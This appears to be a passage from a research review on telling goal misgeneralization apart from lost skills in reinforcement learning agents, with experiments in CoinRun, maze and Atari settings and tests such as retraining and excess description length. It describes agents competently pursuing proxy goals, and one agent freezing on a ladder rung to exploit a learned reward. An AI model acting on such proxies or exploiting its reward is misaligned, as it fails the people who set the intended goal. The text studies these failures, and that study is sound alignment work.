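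They also measured two baselines. An agent on its way to a yellow line stepped on an invisible object about 20% of the time, so they counted picking an object in 80% of runs as a full preference for it. A trained agent took about 4 steps to reach an object and a random agent took about 96, so they could check whether each agent had kept its skill after the change.

They then trained 100 agents that differed only in the random seed, a number that determines the network's starting state and which levels it trains on. With a red line and a yellow gem, most agents kept their skill and strongly preferred the gem, as in the original experiment. A few were just as skilled but had no preference.

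When a green line replaced the red one, many agents now preferred the line to the yellow gem, while others still chose the gem. If their goal had been "go to yellow", the change should have made no difference. With a blue line, some agents also lost some of their skill, so that test did not measure preference alone.

Ramanauskas and Şimşek explain this by noting that the agent receives each image as three separate grids of numbers, one each for red, green and blue. Yellow shows up in both the red and green grids. A green line therefore looks just like the old yellow one to an agent that had learned to spot the line in the green grid, while the yellow gem is the closer match for an agent that relied on the red grid.

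If this explanation is right, agents that prefer a green line to a red line should also tend to prefer the yellow gem to the red line. Ramanauskas and Şimşek tested this on plain black backgrounds and found the tendency, but the first preference accounted for only 56% of the variation in the second, less than they had expected. One agent preferred the green line to the red line but the red line to the yellow gem, and they suggest that it may have learned the shape after all.

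The new description is better than "go to yellow", but it is still incomplete, and it doesn't describe every agent that the same training procedure produces. Among 512 agents trained on a white line, only one combined high skill with a strong preference for a white gem over a yellow line. A diagnosis of one agent may therefore not hold for another trained the same way.

### Goals that look like breakdowns

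The Keys and Chests agent's failure was better explained by a wrong goal than by a lost skill, because it made detours to collect real keys, although it sometimes looked stuck in a corner while trying to reach the pictures of its own keys. When chests were plentiful, "collect keys" and "open chests" led to nearly the same behaviour, since every key was useful. When keys outnumbered chests instead, half the keys were useless, and stopping to fetch them delayed the reward. Langosco and colleagues suggest that the agent learned to value keys partly because collecting them gave more frequent signs of progress than opening chests.

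Moving the pictures to another corner could test their reading of the corner behaviour directly. An agent that collects keys should follow the pictures, whereas one with a navigation fault would have no reason to.

*Mitigating Goal Misgeneralization via Minimax Regret* uses a rebuilt version of this environment, in which most training levels have 3 keys and 10 chests and the test levels have 10 keys and 3 chests. It scores each run by both the intended goal and the proxy. When training included too few levels that distinguish the two goals, standard training produced agents that scored badly on the intended goal in the test levels but well on the proxy, whereas agents that had lost their skill would have scored badly on both.

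An even more static example comes from the Atari game *Montezuma's Revenge*, in which the player has to use a ladder to get a key. *Misalignment from Treating Means as Ends* (2025) discusses an agent that climbed to the top rung and stayed there indefinitely. Ibarz and colleagues had trained it in 2018 on a learned reward function that rewarded reaching the top rung. Completing the level would have ended the game, and the reward with it. Since the reward was wrong, this is not goal misgeneralization in Shah and colleagues' sense, but it shows how easily a motionless agent can be mistaken for a broken one. A simple check would be to put the agent back at the foot of the ladder, because a frozen agent would not climb up again.

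Changing the length of an episode can also distinguish between goals that fit the same training behaviour. The post *Reinforcement Learning Goal Misgeneralization* lists several such goals for Monster Gridworld, where an agent scores by collecting apples and needs shields to survive contact with monsters. Training episodes were short and had five monsters. The agent might have learned to collect both apples and shields, to collect shields only while there were monsters, or to collect exactly five shields and then apples. In longer episodes, it kept collecting shields after the last monster was gone and ended up with far more than it needed, which fits only the first goal.

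### Mapping preferences over many environments

Researchers can vary a factor over its whole range instead of testing one pair of candidate goals at a time. *Mitigating Goal Misgeneralization via Minimax Regret* kept the walls and the mouse's starting square fixed and moved the cheese to 122 different positions. It coloured each position by the average reward the mouse earned when the cheese was there, producing maps of where the mouse still gets the cheese. With better training methods, or more distinguishing levels in training, the mouse succeeded for a larger share of the positions. Langosco and colleagues enlarged the region of the maze in which the cheese could appear during training. The agent did better as the region grew, but kept using location as a proxy until the region was quite large. Agents can evidently learn many policies between a pure "go to the corner" and a pure "go to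 the cheese".

Brown and Young (2026), in *Understanding Goal Generalisation in Sequential Reinforcement Learning*, mapped preferences on a much larger scale. They trained 108 agents in 8 by 8 mazes to reach an object of a particular colour and shape, such as a red cross. Twelve agents had a single target throughout, and the other 96 trained on one target and then on a second. Each test maze contained two objects from a set of 24, some of which had a colour or shape that no agent had seen in training. They ran each agent for 100 episodes on each of the 276 possible pairs, nearly three million episodes in total. They recorded which object the agent reached first, and how often it reached neither within 200 steps.

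Training had not taught these agents how to choose between two objects, so their choices might have been erratic. To check, Brown and Young gave every object a score for each agent and assumed that the probability of choosing A over B depends only on the difference between the scores:

P(A over B) = 1 / (1 + e^(−(score(A) − score(B))))

Equal scores give a probability of 50%, and a lead of 2 gives about 88%. The 24 scores replace 276 choice rates, but this works only if the choices roughly fit a single ranking. No set of scores can describe an agent that prefers A to B, B to C and C to A. Brown and Young fitted the scores on three quarters of the pairs and used them to predict which object the agent would reach more often in each remaining pair. The predictions were right 89.73% of the time, compared with about 50% for guessing.

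That is strong evidence that these agents, taken together, were not just wandering. But the accuracy figure only compares the two objects, so an agent that reached neither in most episodes could still look coherent in the few where it reached one. One has to read the figure alongside the rate of "neither".

Two of the findings also affect which goals count as candidates. Shape usually influenced the agents' choices more than colour, so the preference for colour in the gem-or-line maze does not hold generally. Preferences from the first stage of training survived the second, even for features the second target lacked. An agent's alternative goal may therefore come from a stage of training that its designers are no longer considering.

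### Goals that depend on the situation

It is harder to tell which goal an agent has if it goes to one place in some mazes and to another place in others. Mini, Grietzer and colleagues (2023) studied such an agent in *Understanding and Controlling a Maze-Solving Policy Network*. Langosco and colleagues had trained the network with the cheese always somewhere in the top right 5 by 5 squares. When the cheese could be anywhere, the agent reached it in some mazes but went to the top right corner instead in others. Anyone who expected a single destination might have concluded that the agent was broken.

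Mini and colleagues asked whether features of the maze predict where the agent goes. Each maze has only one direct route between any two squares, so the routes to the cheese and to the corner start out together and split at one square, which they call the decision square. If the cheese lies on the way to the corner, there is no decision square. They ran the agent in 10,000 mazes and kept the 5,239 that had a decision square and the cheese outside the training region. Always predicting that the agent would get the cheese was correct 71.4% of the time.

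They then used logistic regression, a standard method for estimating the probability of a yes-or-no outcome, with three features of each maze:

- the straight-line distance from the cheese to the top right corner
- the number of steps from the decision square to the cheese
- the straight-line distance from the decision square to the cheese

The agent was less likely to get the cheese when any of these was larger. On mazes not used in the fitting, the predictions were correct 82.4% of the time, with a little over a third fewer errors than the simple guess. The agent's choice of destination was therefore partly predictable.

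Mini and colleagues started with eleven features, many of them strongly correlated, which can make a regression misleading. They kept the three whose effects never changed direction over 2,000 random splits of the data. The distance from the cheese to the corner mattered most, since accuracy fell to 75.9% without it. Leaving out either of the other two lowered accuracy by less than one percentage point, presumably because each can largely replace the other.

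These results are also hard to read as evidence about goals, because the regression predicts whether the agent reached the cheese, which depends on its skill as well as its goal. A longer route offers more chances to go wrong, so even an agent that always heads for the cheese would reach it less often when the cheese is far away.

Peli and Alex, two members of the team, addressed this in a companion post by editing mazes by hand. They lengthened the route from the decision square to the cheese without changing the straight-line distances, and measured only how likely the agent's first move from the decision square was to be towards the cheese. That probability reliably fell, and errors that accumulate along the route cannot explain a change in the first move. They describe their analysis as non-rigorous, and the evidence that the straight-line distance from the decision square to the cheese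 has an effect is weaker. In a second batch of 10,000 runs, leaving out that distance did not change the accuracy.

Peli and Alex also considered a simpler account, in which the cheese and the corner each have a fixed value, discounted by the time it takes to reach them. If so, only the number of steps should matter, because the agent can't walk through walls. The influence of straight-line distance counts against this account. They think it more likely that cheese attracts the agent more strongly in situations that resemble its training, where the cheese was nearby and close to the corner. They allow that a more sophisticated fixed goal might still fit.

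Mini and colleagues found the same pattern in 13 networks, trained with the cheese in top right regions from 3 by 3 to 15 by 15 squares. In all of them, the agent was less likely to get the cheese when the cheese was many steps from the decision square or far from the corner. Two other networks, trained with the smallest regions, did not pursue cheese outside the top right 5 by 5 squares.

Consistency is still a useful criterion for such agents, but it has to apply to the rule that links situations to destinations. An agent that competently follows the rule "go to the cheese if it is close, and otherwise to the corner" has a goal of sorts, but it will look inconsistent to anyone who tracks only where it ends up. The rule has to predict the agent's behavior in mazes that were not used to formulate it, because a rule with enough conditions can fit any set of runs. The agent should also arrive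 somewhere identifiable when it does not go to the cheese, because an agent that can follow short routes but gets lost on long ones would also show a regular pattern of success and failure.

The two-destination rule didn't cover every maze. In some, the agent went neither to the cheese nor to the corner. The team had expected to find those two goals and at first dismissed such mazes as exceptions. The original post, *Understanding and controlling a maze-solving policy network*, calls this a mistake and concludes that the agent's goals are richer than the two the team had looked for.

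## How can one check that the agent's skills survived the change?

A mouse that runs past the cheese to the corner of a maze has kept some of its skills, but that doesn't show that it could have reached the cheese. Shah and colleagues call a failure goal misgeneralization only if the agent could have achieved the intended goal. Langosco and colleagues don't require this, so the two teams can classify the same failure differently.

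### Two definitions

Shah and colleagues call a model capable of a task in a given setting if someone can tune it to do the task well there quickly, compared with learning the task from scratch. Tuning might mean rewording a prompt or training the model a little further on a small amount of data. By their definition, goal misgeneralization occurs if, in the changed environment, the model is capable of the intended goal but its untuned behaviour does not fit that goal and does fit some other goal. They call their definition of capability provisional and hope others will improve it.

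They adapted it from Chen and colleagues' *Evaluating Large Language Models Trained on Code* (2021), which tested a program-writing model called Codex. That paper counts a model as capable of a task if prompting, a little fine-tuning or changes to its internals can make it do so, provided that the technique "harnesses capabilities latent in the model rather than adding new capabilities". This is circular as a test, because one would already have to know whether the model had the capability. Comparing the speed of tuning with the speed of learning from scratch avoids this problem, since both speeds can be measured.

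Chen and colleagues also accept indirect evidence. If a model can do a task that requires a certain skill, then it has that skill. A mouse that crosses many unfamiliar mazes to reach a corner must be able to find its way around walls, and we can establish this without retraining it. But reaching a corner doesn't require locating cheese, so this evidence doesn't show that the mouse has every skill the intended goal requires.

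Shah and colleagues illustrate their definition with a program that books flights for a user, Alice. The program scores each flight by a weighted sum of its cost, its number of stops and whether it involves night travel, then picks the flight with the highest score. Alice's own weights are −1, −5 and −3, so she dislikes all three. Her past bookings fit those weights, but they also fit 1, −5 and 2, which the program happens to learn. It then books expensive night flights.

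For such a simple program, quick tuning can mean changing the three numbers. Alice's weights are one possible setting, so the program is capable of the intended goal, and the failure is goal misgeneralization. But no setting would make the program choose the trip with the fewest daytime flights, because it has no feature that counts them. If Alice had wanted that trip, the same expensive bookings would have been a capability failure under this definition.

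Langosco and colleagues' Definition 2.1 requires only low reward and goal-directed behaviour. Suppose the cheese is behind a door, the mouse has never learned to open doors, and it walks to the corner by the shortest route. Under Definition 2.1, its goal has misgeneralized. Shah and colleagues would call this a capability failure, assuming the mouse would learn to open doors no faster than a beginner. They argue that their extra condition identifies the situations of concern more precisely.

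That is true if the concern is an agent that could do the right thing and doesn't. But if the concern is the damage a competent agent can do on its way to the wrong place, the door makes no difference, and Definition 2.1 fits better. A diagnosis can avoid the dispute by reporting both where the agent was heading and whether it could have reached the intended target. The door still matters for the remedy, because even a mouse that wanted the cheese couldn't get past it.

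### What could any agent have scored?

Some changed levels are impossible to solve. In *Mitigating Goal Misgeneralization via Minimax Regret*, the program that generates the 13-by-13 test mazes places a wall on each square with a probability of 25% and does not check that the mouse can reach the cheese. If the cheese is unreachable, a mouse that walks purposefully to the corner gets no reward and can meet both conditions of Definition 2.1, although no mouse could have done better.

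The same paper finds the best possible score in each maze with a shortest-path algorithm. Rewards in this environment shrink with delay, by a factor γ for every step, so if the shortest path to the cheese has d steps, the best score is:

γ^(d − 1)

If γ is 0.99, for example, a perfect mouse scores 0.91 when the cheese is 10 steps away, 0.68 when it is 40 steps away, and 0 when it is out of reach. So even a mouse with the right goal and undamaged skills scores lower when the cheese is moved further away.

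A check for solvability has to account for rules that end the episode, as well as for walls. In another environment from the paper, the maze contains a dish as well as the cheese, and the episode ends as soon as the mouse reaches either. A dish in a narrow corridor can therefore block the only route to the cheese, even though the mouse can step on it.

Another way to find the ceiling is to train agents on the test conditions. *Mitigating Goal Misgeneralization via Minimax Regret* uses agents trained only on distinguishing levels to show the highest score one can expect. This ceiling may be lower than the one from the shortest-path algorithm, because the network and the training method also limit the score. It is the fairer comparison for judging what this kind of agent could have learned to do.

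### Monster Gridworld

Shah and colleagues used agents trained on the test conditions in Monster Gridworld, a game that starts with five apples, five shields and five monsters. Each shield can destroy one monster. Monsters have a 20% chance of moving twice in a turn, so the agent cannot just outrun them. The best policy is to concentrate on shields while monsters remain and on apples afterwards.

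They trained agents on episodes of 25, 100 or 200 steps, ten agents for each length. They left out the best and the worst of each ten and ran the remaining eight for 100 episodes of 200 steps. Every agent had trained for at least three billion steps and its performance had levelled off, so a lack of practice does not explain the differences.

In the 200-step episodes, the agents trained on 25-step episodes collected more shields and fewer apples than those trained on 200-step episodes, so agents of the same design could do better. The agents trained on 100-step episodes also faced longer episodes than in training, but they behaved almost exactly like those trained on 200, so extra length alone evidently does not break an agent's skills. The 25-step agents lacked experience of a world without monsters, because monsters were almost always present during the first 25 steps.

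Shah and colleagues also ran an agent that moved at random. Once the monsters were gone, the agents trained on 100 or 200 steps picked up shields at about the same rate as the random agent, as you would expect if they were stepping on them by accident. The agents trained on 25 steps kept collecting shields capably, which is hard to explain as an accident.

These comparisons do not directly test whether a 25-step agent could have concentrated on apples after the monsters had gone. There is good indirect evidence that it could, because it collected some apples and walking to an apple takes the same moves as walking to a shield. But Shah and colleagues' own definition requires retraining the failing agent, and here they compared it with other agents instead.

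### When a random score hides a skill

An agent can score no better than a random one without having lost its skills, as Tree Gridworld, another of Shah and colleagues' environments, shows. The agent earns a reward of 1 for each tree it chops down, and new trees appear more slowly when few are left. The intended goal is to chop sustainably. The agent learns continuously, without separate training and test phases, and at first it gets so good at chopping that it usually destroys the whole forest.

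To follow what the agent had learned, they measured its "affinity" for trees. They placed a given number of trees on the grid, replaced each felled tree at once, and ran the agent for 200 steps. They then compared its total reward with that of a random policy and that of a greedy policy, which always goes for trees:

affinity = (agent − random) / (greedy − random)

If a random policy fells 10 trees, a greedy one 60 and the agent 35, the affinity is 25/50, or 0.5.

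Late in training, the agent's affinity was near zero when there were one to six trees and rose sharply at seven. With six trees it did about as well as a random policy. It could chop, because it did so with seven, but it had learned to leave a small forest alone. If the experimenters had tested it only with a few trees, they might have concluded that it had never learned to chop.

### The invisible coin

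In *CoinRun*, the corresponding baseline is an agent that can't see the coin. Langosco and colleagues' agents missed the coin slightly less often than this baseline, so the coin may have attracted them a little. Shah and colleagues also trained agents with the coin at the end of the level, but their agents earned nearly the same reward whether or not the coin was visible, which suggests that they hit it only by chance.

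The two studies trained different agents. Langosco and colleagues used a network without memory and trained it on 100,000 levels, while Shah and colleagues used a network with a memory component, a different training algorithm and about 100 million levels. The studies also placed the coin differently. Langosco and colleagues put it at a random accessible location, whereas Shah and colleagues chose a horizontal position and dropped the coin until it landed on something solid. A coin on the agent's path is easier to hit by accident than one on a ledge above it.

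The two teams also measured different things. Shah and colleagues' average reward gives the share of levels in which the agent got the coin, since only the coin earns a reward. Langosco and colleagues counted the levels in which the agent reached the end without the coin. Deaths lower that count too, just as collecting the coin does. If a coin in an unfamiliar place made some agents run into a monster, they would appear to misgeneralize less often even though they collected no more coins.

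Chance is a less likely explanation. Shah and colleagues ran ten agents for 1,000 episodes each. If agents get the coin about half the time, the 95% margin of error for the difference between the visible and invisible conditions is about 1.4 percentage points, ignoring differences between the agents. They could have missed an attraction that changed the rate by one point, but probably not one that changed it by four.

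The results are compatible if the coin had a weak effect on some agents and none on others. Either way, the control rules out one kind of capability failure, in which the agent tries to get the coin and fails. Such an agent should have behaved differently when the coin disappeared from view, and these agents hardly did. But the control doesn't show that they could have reached the coin if they had tried. A player can reach a coin in an "accessible" location, but an agent that has only had to get to the end of the level may not have learned the necessary jump.

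Langosco and colleagues measured capability failure only on the training levels, and goal misgeneralization on the levels with the moved coin. Suppose an agent dies or gets stuck in 3% of the training levels and reaches the end without the coin in 45% of the changed ones. The published measures would be the same whether it collected the coin in the other 55% of the changed levels, or collected it in 40% and died or got stuck in 15%, five times as often as in training.

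Langosco and colleagues' counts don't show how often moving the coin also damaged the agent's skills. To measure this, they could have reported how often the agent got the coin, reached the end without it, died, or got stuck on the same changed levels. Their main finding still holds, because the agent crossed a changed level alive in every run they counted as goal misgeneralization.

### Testing two changes separately and together

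Skills can also fail for reasons unrelated to the goal, such as noise in the image. If the cheese moves and the image gets worse at the same time, a low score could come from either change or from both. One way to find out is to test every combination of the two changes. The following numbers are invented.

A mouse has learned to find cheese in the top right corner. Experimenters either leave the cheese there or put it elsewhere, and either leave the mouse's view clean or add noise to it. They run each of the four combinations 100 times, always in new, solvable mazes. A run continues after the mouse reaches the cheese, so the mouse can reach both the cheese and the corner.

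| Position of the cheese | View | Reached the cheese | Reached the corner |
|---|---|---|---|
| In the corner | Clean | 95 | 95 |
| Elsewhere | Clean | 10 | 90 |
| In the corner | Disturbed | 40 | 40 |
| Elsewhere | Disturbed | 5 | 38 |

With a clean view, moving the cheese reduces how often the mouse reaches it from 95 times to 10, but the mouse still reaches the corner 90 times, down from 95. It still crosses mazes well, but it is heading for the corner. It may have reached the cheese those ten times only because the cheese was on the way.

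Disturbing the view while the cheese is in the corner reduces arrivals from 95 to 40. The mouse has lost some of its skill. A preference for the corner can't explain the drop, because going to the corner would have earned the reward.

If the experimenters had made both changes at once and counted only arrivals at the cheese, they would have seen 5 and might have concluded that the mouse had only lost its skill. Counting arrivals at the corner shows that it also has the wrong goal. With the cheese moved, disturbing the mouse's view reduces its arrivals at the corner from 90 to 38. With the cheese still in the corner, the same disturbance reduces them from 95 to 40. About 42% of arrivals remain in both cases, so the disturbance seems to damage the mouse's navigation without changing its destination.

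The cheese count is a poor measure of that damage once the cheese has moved. It falls from 10 to 5, and with 100 runs each, a gap of that size could easily be chance. A mouse that isn't looking for the cheese rarely reaches it, so damage to its skills can't lower the count much. For the same reason, the separate losses don't add up to the combined loss. Moving the cheese reduces arrivals by 85 and disturbing the view reduces them by 55, a total of 140, but the two changes together reduce them by only 90.

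A different result in the second row would have changed the diagnosis. If the mouse had reached the corner only 15 times with a clean view, that would have meant that moving the cheese had either disrupted its navigation or sent it somewhere else. The experimenters would then have had to find out where it went.

Published experiments cover parts of such a table. In *Mitigating Goal Misgeneralization via Minimax Regret*, the agents that scored well on the proxy in levels that distinguish the goal from the proxy also scored well in levels where the two coincide. Shah and colleagues tested their sphere-visiting agent with a misleading partner and, separately, with a flipped view. Testing it with both at once would complete the table.

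### Retraining the agent

Even the full table does not show that the mouse could reach cheese in the middle of a maze, because the mouse has only shown that it can reach a corner. Shah and colleagues' definition suggests a more direct test, which is to retrain the failing mouse on mazes with the cheese in random places, train a fresh network on the same mazes, and compare how many training steps each needs to reach the same success rate.

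Suppose the fresh network needs 100 million steps. The mouse already had most of the necessary skill if it needs 2 million, but most of what it learned was new if it needs 80 million. A result of 30 million would be unclear, because Shah and colleagues do not say how few steps count as "quickly". Neither team reports this test for its *CoinRun* agents. Both trained new agents with more varied coin positions, which shows that agents of this kind can learn to get the coin, but does not show how close the failing agents already were to being able to do so.

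Slow retraining is hard to interpret too. A mouse that always heads straight for the corner rarely comes across the cheese, so it rarely receives a reward to learn from. It might have every skill it needs and still take a long time to change. Experimenters could speed up retraining with examples of successful routes, but the examples might teach it how to find the cheese.

In the comments on Mikulik's *2-D Robustness*, William_S also proposed counting training steps, in this case the number a new system needs to perform as well as the agent on the goal the agent seems to be pursuing. William_S wanted a measure of competence that depends less on human judgement.

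This would correctly rate stuck agents as having little skill. If a mouse sits in the corner where it started, "be in this corner" describes its behaviour well, but a new network would learn to stay put almost at once, so the count would be low. Matching a mouse that reaches a distant corner in 90 mazes out of 100 would take far longer. But the count also depends on how hard the reward is to discover, so a simple action with a rare reward could look like a great skill. William_S considered training the new system to imitate the agent's moves instead, but found it less clear how to tell when the copy had become as competent as the original.

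The proposal can't replace a capability control, though, because it doesn't measure skill at the intended goal. A mouse that never learned to open doors could still get a high count for its trips to the corner.

### Does retraining reveal a skill or teach it?

A mouse that finds the cheese after retraining may have been able to find it all along, or it may have just learned how. Researchers who fine-tune language models face the same problem, and distinguish eliciting a capability the model already has from teaching it a new one. Donoway, Joren and colleagues (2026) argue in *Excess Description Length of Learning Generalizable Predictors* that the usual measures do not cleanly separate the two. A model with a hidden skill and a model without it can have the same score before fine-tuning, and both can improve with more data. One measure they find inadequate is the number of examples a model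 needs, which is close to what Shah and colleagues' definition relies on.

Their alternative, excess description length (EDL), uses the whole course of training. The loss on an example is the number of bits it takes to encode the correct answer using the model's predictions, so better predictions mean a lower loss. One records the loss on each new example just before the model trains on it, adds up these losses over n examples, and subtracts n times the final model's average loss on test data:

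EDL = Σ (loss on each example before training on it) − n × (final test loss)

Suppose two models both start with a loss of 2 bits and reach 0.2 bits after 100 examples. The first has a hidden skill, and its loss drops to 0.2 after a single example. The second has to learn the skill, and its loss falls by 0.018 bits with each example. If training stops after four examples, the EDL per example is 0.45 bits for the first model and 0.045 for the second. If it stops after 100, the figures are 0.018 and 0.91. EDL per example falls with more data when the model already had the skill, and rises while the model is still learning it. Donoway and colleagues likewise treat rising EDL per example as a sign of teaching.

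In simplified models of learning, a learner can need fewer examples to choose among a few rules it can already follow than to learn a skill with many separate parts. One well-chosen example can eliminate all but the right rule. Likewise, a mouse that could already go either to the corner or to the cheese might need only a few mazes where the cheese is away from the corner. To learn a skill with many parts, the learner has to encounter each part at least once. If each example shows one of 20 equally common parts, that takes about 72 examples on average.

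This is of limited help with a failing mouse. Donoway and colleagues present these models as conceptual illustrations, and the value of EDL depends on the training algorithm. Early gains can also come from learning the required answer format, which can obscure how the skill itself develops. EDL is also designed for training on examples with correct answers, which a mouse learning from rewards doesn't have. The experimenters could supply the best move for every position, but they would then be training the mouse in a different way.

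The choice of training method does not show whether the skills survived, either. *On Distinguishing Capability Elicitation from Capability Creation in Post-Training* (2026) points out that training on good demonstrations can give a model behaviours it would not have produced on its own. But if reinforcement learning keeps the model close to its original version, it may only make existing behaviours more frequent. That suggests retraining the mouse with reinforcement learning and limiting how far its policy may change, although the limit could also stop it from unlearning its habit of going to the corner.

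Fast retraining can also be misleading if the agent learns a new proxy. *Mechanistically analyzing the effects of fine-tuning on procedurally defined tasks* (2023) notes that a model may do well on its fine-tuning data by recognizing some incidental feature, without being able to do the task in general. If the retraining mazes all had their cheese in the bottom right, the mouse might quickly learn to go there, and its recovery would show only that it can reach another corner. The experimenters therefore need to test it afterwards with the cheese in places that the retraining did not include.

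To find out why the mouse recovers quickly, the experimenters could also give the same retraining to a network that has learned to cross mazes but has never encountered cheese. If this network learns to find the cheese as quickly as the failing mouse, the mouse's quick recovery reflects its general skill at mazes. If the mouse learns much faster, it had probably already learned something about cheese.

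## What if the agent cannot see or does not recognise the intended target?

An agent that has never learned to tell cheese from its surroundings cannot pursue it, however well it navigates mazes. Its failure may look exactly like that of an agent that sees the cheese and goes elsewhere. Langosco and colleagues allow for both explanations in *CoinRun*. They write that the agent "might not recognize the coin when it is positioned elsewhere", which would explain why it runs competently to the wrong place. They count this as goal misgeneralization, although failing to recognise a coin sounds more like a fault of perception.

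### Two readings of the missed coin

The wrong-goal reading is that the agent runs right regardless of the coin. The recognition reading is that the agent is trying to reach the coin but recognises it only beside the end wall, where every coin was during training. On this second reading, the agent heads for the end wall when it doesn't recognise a coin because that is where coins have always been.

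Changes to a coin in the middle of the level could help to separate the two:

| Change to the coin | Wrong goal: the agent just runs right | Failed recognition: the agent is after coins |
|---|---|---|
| Make it larger | No detours, but more accidental hits | Detours if the coin was too small to see, none if its unfamiliar place is the problem |
| Put it in the agent's path | Takes it by accident | Takes it by accident |
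| Mark it with a piece of end wall | No detours | Detours to the coin, but not to a piece of wall on its own |

Putting the coin in the agent's path is useless as a test, because the agent would touch it and end the level whether or not it was aiming for the coin. A larger coin needs a new base rate, measured with an invisible coin of the same size. The mark has to be something the agent knows from training. An agent that had never seen an arrow or a bright outline wouldn't know what it meant, so we could learn nothing from its failure to respond. The piece of wall also needs a control without a coin, since an agent that heads for walls would go to it anyway.

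Langosco and colleagues did not run these tests, but some of their results are relevant. Agents trained with the coin placed at random in just 2% of levels were much better at getting moved coins, so the coin is not too small for this kind of network to see. The coin made no clear difference to the critic's estimates even at the end of the level, where recognition should have been easiest. This is evidence against failed recognition as the explanation for the critic's estimates, though not necessarily for the actor's behaviour.

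Failing to recognise the coin and not having it as a goal may not always be competing explanations. Training never required the agent to distinguish the coin from the wall beside it. If nothing in the network responds to coins anywhere, the agent neither recognises nor pursues them, and both explanations hold. Asking which one is correct makes sense only if coins affect the agent in some places and not in others.

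The label also depends on the definition. Under Langosco and colleagues' Definition 2.1, the label is the same on both readings, since the definition requires only low reward and goal-directed behaviour. Under Shah and colleagues' definition, it would depend on how quickly the agent could learn to find moved coins.

### The opponent's paddle

Agents can also fail because they rely on the wrong cue. In the Atari game *Pong*, two players hit a ball back and forth with paddles. The game moves the opponent's paddle up and down to follow the ball, so the height of that paddle is a good guide to the height of the ball. *Interpretable Concept Bottlenecks to Align Reinforcement Learning Agents* (Delfosse, Sztwiertnia and colleagues, 2024) found that agents learned to place their own paddle by watching the opponent's instead of the ball. When the opponent was hidden but kept playing, the agents could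 no longer even catch the ball.

A later study, *Deep Reinforcement Learning Agents are not even close to Human Intelligence* (Blüml, Tatai and colleagues, 2025), tested agents from six training methods on a version of the game in which the opponent stands still whenever the ball is moving towards the agent. The score is the agent's points minus the opponent's, with a maximum of 21. Agents from five of the methods scored between 5 and 20 in the original game and between −18 and −13 in the changed version. Agents trained with the sixth, IMPALA, which also used a more complex network, went from 9 to 6, a drop within the margin of error. So training on this game does not always make an agent depend on the opponent's paddle.

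Delfosse and colleagues call this goal misalignment. Judged by behaviour alone, it looks more like a capability failure, because the agent stops returning the ball and does nothing else well. One could say that its goal was to stay level with the opponent, but saying that it relied on the wrong cue explains more.

It explains why the habit earned points in training, and it shows that the agent needs the ball's position instead of the opponent's to fix the problem.

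Delfosse and colleagues made that repair in agents called SCoBots, which list the objects on the screen, compute relations between them, such as distances, and choose an action based on those relations. A person can delete a relation before training. Deleting the vertical distance between the two paddles forced the agent to use the ball, which fixed the problem.

*HackAtari* (2024), which introduced a set of altered Atari games, uses "goal misgeneralization" for all such shortcut learning in reinforcement learning. This obscures a useful distinction between an agent with a wrong goal, which goes on doing something else well, and an agent with a wrong cue, which may fail at everything once the cue is gone.

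### Failing at easier games

Blüml and colleagues applied the same idea to many games. To rule out added difficulty as an explanation, they mostly chose changes that should make the game easier or leave it about as hard. They checked this by having about 130 people practise one of 15 games for 10 to 15 minutes, then play the original and an altered version for 15 minutes each. People's scores rose in 13 of the games, but the trained agents' scores fell sharply in most of them.

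The people always played the altered version last, so some of their improvement may come from practice. That cannot explain why the agents collapsed, but the collapse has different causes in different games. These are the scores of agents trained with PPO, the method Langosco and colleagues used:

| Game | Change | Original score | Score after the change |
|---|---|---|---|
| *Boxing* | The agent's boxer turns red | 99 | −1 |
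| *Breakout* | All the blocks turn red | 391 | 413 |
| *Breakout* | The paddle and ball turn red | 391 | 4 |
| *Freeway* | All the cars stand still | 31 | 8 |
| *Kangaroo* | No monkeys or coconuts | 13,525 | 0 |

In *Boxing*, the rules and the necessary moves stayed the same, so the most likely fault is perception. In *Breakout*, the agents coped with red blocks but not with a red paddle and ball, which narrows the fault down further. Blüml and colleagues also tested agents that receive a description of the objects instead of raw pixels. Colour changes hardly affected these agents, as you would expect if the ordinary agents could still play but could no longer pick out the objects.

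*Freeway*, in which a chicken has to cross a busy road, is harder to diagnose. Agents trained with a method called C51 scored 32 in normal traffic, 0 in one version where all the cars stood still, and 34 in another. IMPALA agents scored 35 in the first stopped-car version and 11 in the second. Both kinds of agent could therefore cross a road with stationary cars in at least one version. Something about how the cars stood seems to have mattered, perhaps as a cue for when to move, but it cannot be identified from the scores alone.

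*Kangaroo* comes closest to a wrong goal. The player is a mother kangaroo who must reach her joey and also earns points for collecting fruit and punching enemies. Blüml and colleagues say that agents put killing enemies before the rescue. If so, removing the enemies left them with nothing to pursue. But the agents were rewarded for punches, so this would be a badly chosen reward, not goal misgeneralization in Shah and colleagues' sense. The agents would also score 0 if they had used enemies as a cue for when to climb, or had got stuck at the first ladder. To test whether they pursue enemies, one could put a single harmless monkey far from the joey and see whether the agent crosses the level to reach it.

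### Targets that do not exist

Agents that plan by proposing targets for themselves can also go wrong when they imagine a target they cannot reach. *Brain-Inspired Planning for Better Generalization in Reinforcement Learning* studies this problem.

Its main test environment is a grid with lava, a sword, a shield and a monster. The agent has to collect both items before it approaches the monster, and it cannot drop either. Some imagined targets can never occur, such as a picture of the grid with no agent in it. Others are possible in general but not from the agent's current state. For instance, once the agent has picked up the sword, it can no longer reach a target in which it holds only the shield.

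An agent that plans through an impossible target has a fault in its planning, but it may still move well and have the right final goal, which is to defeat the monster. An observer could think it had the wrong goal, because it heads steadily for a place that doesn't help, or that it had lost its skills, because it wanders near a target it can never reach.

The thesis adds a component that learns how many steps each target is from the current situation. If s is the current situation, s′ the next one and g the target, each observed step updates the estimate D as follows:

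D(s, g) ← 1 + D(s′, g)

The distance is 0 once the agent has reached the target, and infinite if the episode ends before it does. For an impossible target, no step leads to a distance of 0, so the estimated distance keeps growing and the agent learns to reject the target.

This works only if the training data include impossible targets. Agents of this kind usually learn about distances from situations they have reached, so they never learn that some situations they imagine are unreachable. In the main experiments, a quarter of the training targets were therefore ones the agent had imagined, and another quarter came from other episodes of the same task.

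In a planning agent called Skipper, about 3% of the imagined targets were permanently impossible and about 5% were impossible at the time. The new component made Skipper choose such targets much less often, and it did better in levels it had not seen before. The problem was worse for LEAP, an agent that plans a chain of targets. If 8% of targets are impossible, a chain of five random targets has a 34% chance (1 − 0.92⁵) of including at least one impossible target. LEAP failed so often on 12-by-12 grids that the thesis reports its results on 8-by-8 grids instead.

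The experiments measured errors in these estimates, how often the agent chose impossible targets and how often it succeeded. They did not sort the remaining failures into the two kinds, so they do not directly test the thesis's claim that correcting the estimates reduces both.

### Looking inside the network

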